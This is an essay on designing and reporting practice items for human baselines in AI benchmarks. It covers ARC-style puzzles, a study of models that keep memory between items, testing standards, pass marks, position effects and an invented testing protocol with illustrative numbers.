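Even if people and models get the same examples before a test, people keep learning during it. By the time participants in the grammar experiment encountered the hardest error for the fifth time, they had done many other trials with feedback. Chinchilla answered every question with the same few examples and no memory of earlier questions. Most benchmarks likewise present each item to a model in a new conversation.

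Researchers can remove this difference by scoring only one item per person. Webson and colleagues did so in their main experiment, which needed 597 participants. Researchers could instead let the model keep what it learns, which raises the question of how much it would gain.

In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) measured this with puzzles from the first version of ARC. They used 25 rules and had a program create eight different puzzles for each, so each rule recurred but a model could not reuse an old answer. The 200 puzzles came in a mixed order, often with long gaps between puzzles that shared a rule.

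The model saw a label for the rule and one grid to transform. It could ask for up to eight solved examples and submit up to eight wrong answers, each at a cost of one point. Failing a puzzle cost the full 16 points. Afterwards, the model took two tests of 100 puzzles, one with the familiar rules and one with rules it had never met. Lenton and colleagues compared its costs with those of the same model when they wiped its memory before every puzzle:

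share saved = (cost with memory wiped − cost with memory kept) ÷ cost with memory wiped

A model that would lose 4 points per puzzle without memory but loses 3 with it reduces its loss by a fraction of 0.25. For a model that gained nothing from experience, that fraction would be about zero.

| Model and what it kept | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, its own notes | −0.01 | −0.01 |
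| GLM-5.3 Flash, its own notes | 0.12 (0.25 over three runs) | 0.00 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, solved examples replayed automatically | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, notes and programs, with expert advice on what to save | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, a program for each rule, saved automatically | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, changes to its weights | 0.57 | 0.29 |

Just letting a model take notes helped little or not at all, partly because of the software. GLM-5.3 Flash wrote down a rule for every type of puzzle, but the software showed it only six notes at a time and chose them before the next puzzle was known. The software showed the right note on only 40 of the 154 occasions when a rule returned. When advised to write, check and save a program for each rule, the same model made large savings on familiar rules.

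On new rules, only changing the model's weights produced a measurable gain; methods based on notes, examples or programs did not. Qwen3.5-9B solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles before this training and about 50 after it. However, the training taught it to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger model that had expert advice, so it resembled coaching more than unaided practice. Before training, Qwen also solved more of the new puzzles without the software (31) than with it (18), so some of its improvement came from learning to use the software, much as people have to learn a new interface.

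Lenton and colleagues tested no people, used mostly small models and reported their main results on the easiest version of ARC, so their figures cannot show whether people or leading models gain more from experience. But their results parallel those of Ahn and colleagues, whose participants got no better at finding rules over up to 75 puzzles with little in common. If neither people nor note-taking models gain much from unrelated puzzles, starting a model afresh each time should make little difference on a benchmark where every item has a new rule. It could matter much more on a matrix test or a grammar test, where the same few rules return and people can remember them.

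## How should practice items be designed and reported?

How much practice participants need before a benchmark depends on the claim researchers want to test. For a claim about solving unfamiliar puzzles, participants should learn the controls but not the typical rules. For a claim that a model beats people who solve such puzzles regularly, participants should practise until their scores stop rising.

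Testing a claim about expert work, such as reading medical scans, requires experts, because a short practice session cannot teach a newcomer radiology. Even experts need some preparation. Before studies of how well radiologists read scans, researchers commonly hold a training session using scans that are not in the scored set. The radiologists already know how to read scans, so they use the session to learn the viewing software and practise the study's rating scale, for example by scoring each suspicious spot from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be cancer.

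This training can still reveal something about the scored items. Roughly five in a thousand women screened for breast cancer have it, but a study may use a far higher share to avoid needing tens of thousands of scans. Radiologists who learn from the practice scans that cancer is common may call more of the scored scans suspicious. A puzzle tutorial has the same problem when a practice puzzle reveals a rule.

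### What to teach and what to leave out

Professional testing standards support teaching people the format. NCME's *Educational Measurement* (2026) quotes the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which call for an "unobstructed opportunity" for test takers to show where they stand on the construct. *The future is here* (Doğan, 2016), a presentation on the *Standards*, lists a related duty to limit the effect of characteristics unrelated to the construct. A test taker who doesn't know where to find the menu for resizing a grid faces this kind of obstruction.

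The International Test Commission and Association of Test Publishers' *Guidelines for Technology-Based Assessment* (2022) advise organisations that use unfamiliar item formats to explain them, show model answers and offer free practice items, ideally with feedback. They also recommend offering a full-length practice test in the real interface. Full-length practice suits a claim about settled skill, but it would reveal too much before a test of how people discover rules. Similarly, the guidelines advise telling people what a test covers unless this would affect the measurement.

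The guidelines also cite Popham's 1991 principle that preparation should never raise scores without also raising mastery of the subject. They use it to support teaching people how to use controls such as drop-down menus, because people who understand the controls can show the mastery they already have. Taken literally, though, the principle would forbid this teaching, which raises scores on a reasoning test without improving anyone's reasoning. For a benchmark, it is more useful to ask whether practice helps people show the ability being tested or lets them avoid using it.

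A safe way to teach people an answer editor is to have them copy a finished answer into it. In an ARC-style benchmark, the answer might be a five-by-five grid with a red cross in it. The person sets the grid size, chooses the colour and fills in the squares. This teaches the menus and shows that every square counts, but there is no rule to discover. Together, the copying tasks should cover every control and answer type used in the scored items.

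Liu and colleagues limited the tutorial for their ARC-AGI-3 study to the controls. They covered moving, clicking, undoing a move and restarting a level, and warned that the available controls vary from game to game. They did not explain how the objects in the scored games behave.

People can learn the rules of a task from practice items even when the content differs from that of the scored items. In the grammar experiment that Lampinen reanalysed, the 40 training sentences used different words from the scored ones but included every type of sentence. People could therefore learn which structures to expect, although remembering particular words would not help them.

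Directions can also affect scores. Johnson, Penny and Gordon (2008), in *Assessing Performance*, compare two sets of directions for an essay. One gives only the space and the time limit, while the other suggests making an outline and a rough draft. They conclude that scores under the two sets would not be comparable, because students who planned their essays in a US national writing test scored higher on average. A puzzle tutorial that advises people to look for symmetry would cause the same problem, as would a prompt that gives this advice only to the model.

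They say directions should explain how to respond, how to correct a slip, how much time people have and what help they can get. They also recommend practice on any equipment, unless the test is partly about using it.

Feedback on practice items should name the mistake, for example "your grid is three by three, but the answer is five by five". A beginner who sees only "wrong" can't tell whether they misunderstood the rule or misused the editor. Staff can help too. ERB, which provides tests for schools, tells supervisors to give students as much help as they need with instructions and sample questions, but not to help them answer the scored ones.

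### How many practice items are enough?

Researchers can run a pilot to check whether the warm-up is sufficient. They give a small group the warm-up, then a few copying tasks without help, and count the mistakes. Since the answer is on the screen, a wrong grid can't come from a misunderstood rule, as it could in the ARC study by LeGris and colleagues. If mistakes are common, the researchers improve the instructions or add a practice item, and try again with new people.

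A small pilot without mistakes is weak evidence that mistakes are rare. If none of n people makes a mistake, the share of people who would make one could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the 95% confidence level. That is 15% after a pilot with 20 people and 5% after one with 60.

People also learn at different speeds, so a fixed number of practice items will be too few for some and too many for others. A mastery criterion solves this by letting each person practise until they reach a set standard, such as two correct copies in a row. Johnson and colleagues cite Bond and colleagues, who similarly argued that a common understanding of the task matters more than identical instructions.

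A simpler interface reduces the need for practice. Doğan advises test designers to use technological features only if they can't measure the construct without them. Replacing a grid editor with four answer options would prevent most mistakes with the controls, but it would also let people guess or rule out wrong options without finding the rule.

### What a pass mark removes

A pass mark changes who is in the baseline because it excludes people who miss it instead of giving them more practice. Liu and colleagues let people continue only if they finished the practice game within ten minutes. They call this an attention check, but an attentive person who learns slowly could fail it. Someone who needed 15 minutes for the practice game might still have finished the scored games, which allowed up to an hour each.

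This rule suits a study of how successful players think. In a human baseline, it would remove some slow learners who belong in the average.

In an invented example, 100 people try a practice puzzle. Half are strong solvers and half are weak, and ten in each half don't understand the controls.

| Group | People | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong solvers who understand the controls | 40 | 38 |
| Weak solvers who understand the controls | 40 | 28 |
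| Strong solvers confused by the controls | 10 | 4 |
| Weak solvers confused by the controls | 10 | 2 |

Of the 28 people who fail, 14 had no trouble with the controls, and 12 of those 14 are weak solvers. Suppose that, once they know the controls, strong solvers solve 80% of the scored puzzles and weak solvers solve 40%. If the researchers had taught everyone the controls, the average would be 60%. The 72 people who pass would average 63%, assuming they all know the controls by then. The pass mark would therefore raise the baseline by 3 points without making anyone better at solving puzzles.

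A pass mark on copying tasks is likely to exclude fewer weak solvers, because copying a grid requires no reasoning about rules. Researchers should still report how many people failed. If possible, they should let those people do the scored items anyway and publish the average with and without their scores.

### Estimating practice from the order of items

Researchers can also estimate how much people improve during the scored items. They give each person the items in a different random order, record the position of every item, and fit this model:

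log-odds of success = person's ability − item's difficulty + practice term for the item's position

The ability term is higher for people who solve more items, and the difficulty term is higher for items that fewer people solve. The practice term measures the change that comes with an item's position alone, and researchers set it to zero for the first position. A value of 0.6 at the tenth position means the log-odds of solving the item are 0.6 higher than if the same person had met it first. That raises a 50% chance of solving it to 65%, and a 90% chance to about 94%.

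The simplest version adds the same amount for each additional position. Like the straight line that Ahn and colleagues fitted, it can miss early learning if people tire later. Researchers can avoid this by estimating separate values for groups of items, such as two to five and six to ten.

The practice term, whatever its shape, captures only the net effect of learning and fatigue. Suppose each item adds 0.05 to the log-odds through learning and subtracts 0.04 through fatigue. The data would look the same if people gained 0.01 per item from learning and never got tired. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving a random half of participants a break midway. If that half then does better than the other half, fatigue was probably hiding some of the learning.

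Dropout can also distort the estimate. The ability term accounts for weaker people leaving early, but not for people leaving because they have started to tire. When tired people leave, the later positions contain too many answers from people who are still fresh, and the practice term comes out too high.

### Assigning practice at random

The position model cannot show what a warm-up achieves if everyone had the same one. For that, researchers need to assign people at random to different amounts of practice:

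- The no-practice group gets only written directions.
- The brief-practice group also does the copying tasks.
- The extended-practice group does the copying tasks and then 20 complete puzzles with feedback.

Everyone then does the same scored puzzles in random order. If the brief-practice group beats the no-practice group, the difference shows how many points newcomers lose to the interface. Any further lead for the extended-practice group shows what people gain from working on complete puzzles. Half of the scored puzzles could use rules from the extended practice and half could use new ones. If people improved only on the familiar rules, that would mean they had learned those rules rather than a better general method.

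The extended-practice group would reach the scored puzzles more tired than the others. Researchers could hold all the practice sessions a day earlier, or give the other groups an unrelated task of the same length. Long practice will probably also cause more people to drop out, and those who stay may be more able or more patient. Researchers should therefore include everyone assigned to a group in the analysis, and calculate a best and a worst case for missing answers, as LeGris and colleagues did.

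Small effects need large groups. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number is:

people per group = 16 ÷ (difference in SDs)²

Detecting a difference of 0.25 SD, about the average retest gain, requires roughly 250 people per group, or 750 across three groups. Detecting a difference of 0.5 SD requires 64 per group. Online studies can recruit samples of this size, as LeGris and colleagues did.

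### A protocol for an unfamiliar puzzle benchmark

Consider an invented benchmark of 200 grid puzzles with hidden rules. Its designers want to know how well people and a model work out rules that are new to them, and whether practice changes the result. They divide the puzzles into two sets of similar difficulty and recruit 200 adults, who follow these steps:

1. They read directions that cover the goal, the controls, the time limit and how to correct a slip, with no hints about what to look for.
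2. They do at least four copying tasks with feedback, which together use every control, and continue until they get two in a row right. Staff help anyone who is stuck.
3. They solve one complete practice puzzle, in which every red square turns blue. No scored puzzle uses this rule.
4. They do ten scored puzzles in random order, with one attempt at each and no feedback. Half of the people get puzzles from the first set and half from the second.
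5. After a break, they do 20 practice puzzles with feedback. These use the benchmark's typical rules but are not among the 200 scored puzzles.
6. They do ten scored puzzles from the other set, again without feedback.

The first puzzle in step 4 gives the first-item score, and the last five give the later-item score. Step 6 gives the practised score. Because half the people start with each set, a slight difference in difficulty between the sets can't be mistaken for an effect of practice.

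The model gets matching examples in text. For the first-item score, its prompt contains the directions, plus the copying tasks and the practice puzzle with their correct answers, and each scored puzzle comes in a new conversation. For the later-item score, the model works through ten puzzles in one conversation without feedback on its answers, and only the last five count. For the practised score, the prompt also contains the 20 practice puzzles and their answers.

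The choice of examples can affect the result, so researchers should try several sets, as Lampinen did with three different prompts in each main condition. They should also count the answers that the scoring program rejects because of their format. The examples match only the practice people got during the study and do not account for the model's training.

The main results might look like this. The numbers are invented, and the brackets give 95% margins for the human averages.

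| Score | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| First item | 48% (±7) | 61% |
| Items six to ten | 57% (±4) | 62% |
| After 20 practice puzzles | 70% (±3) | 64% |

Here the model does better than people who have just learned the controls, but worse than people who have practised. A paper that reported only the first row would therefore give the opposite impression from one that reported only the last. The margin of error is widest for the first item because each person contributes just one answer.

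The paper should also state how many people started, how many needed extra help, how many dropped out and how long the practice took. Researchers should publish the practice items, the feedback and the model's prompts. The *Standards*, as quoted by Doğan, require a test's specifications to define its item formats and the order of its items. The same information helps readers judge a human baseline. Researchers can report these details alongside the checklist by Wei and colleagues.

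### Cost and the loss of newcomers

If the tutorial takes ten minutes and each puzzle takes two, the first four steps take half an hour and the whole protocol takes an hour and a half, not counting the break. At $15 an hour, testing 200 people would cost $1,500 for the first four steps or $4,500 for all six. A team with less money could have only 60 of them, chosen at random, do the last two steps. This would cut the total to $2,400 but increase the margin of error on the practised score from 3 points to about 5.5.

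Practice also makes people less representative of newcomers. After 30 puzzles and 90 minutes, a participant is no longer like a member of the public seeing the format for the first time. This is a good reason not to use scores from practised participants to support claims about how people handle new problems. The objection is weaker for copying tasks, which don't reveal the rules. But if a benchmark partly measures how quickly people get used to unfamiliar software, even copying tasks teach them too much.

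Newcomers aren't always the right comparison, though. A company considering a model for work its staff do every day will learn little from how people perform in their first ten minutes, so in that case extended practice or experienced participants are worth the cost.
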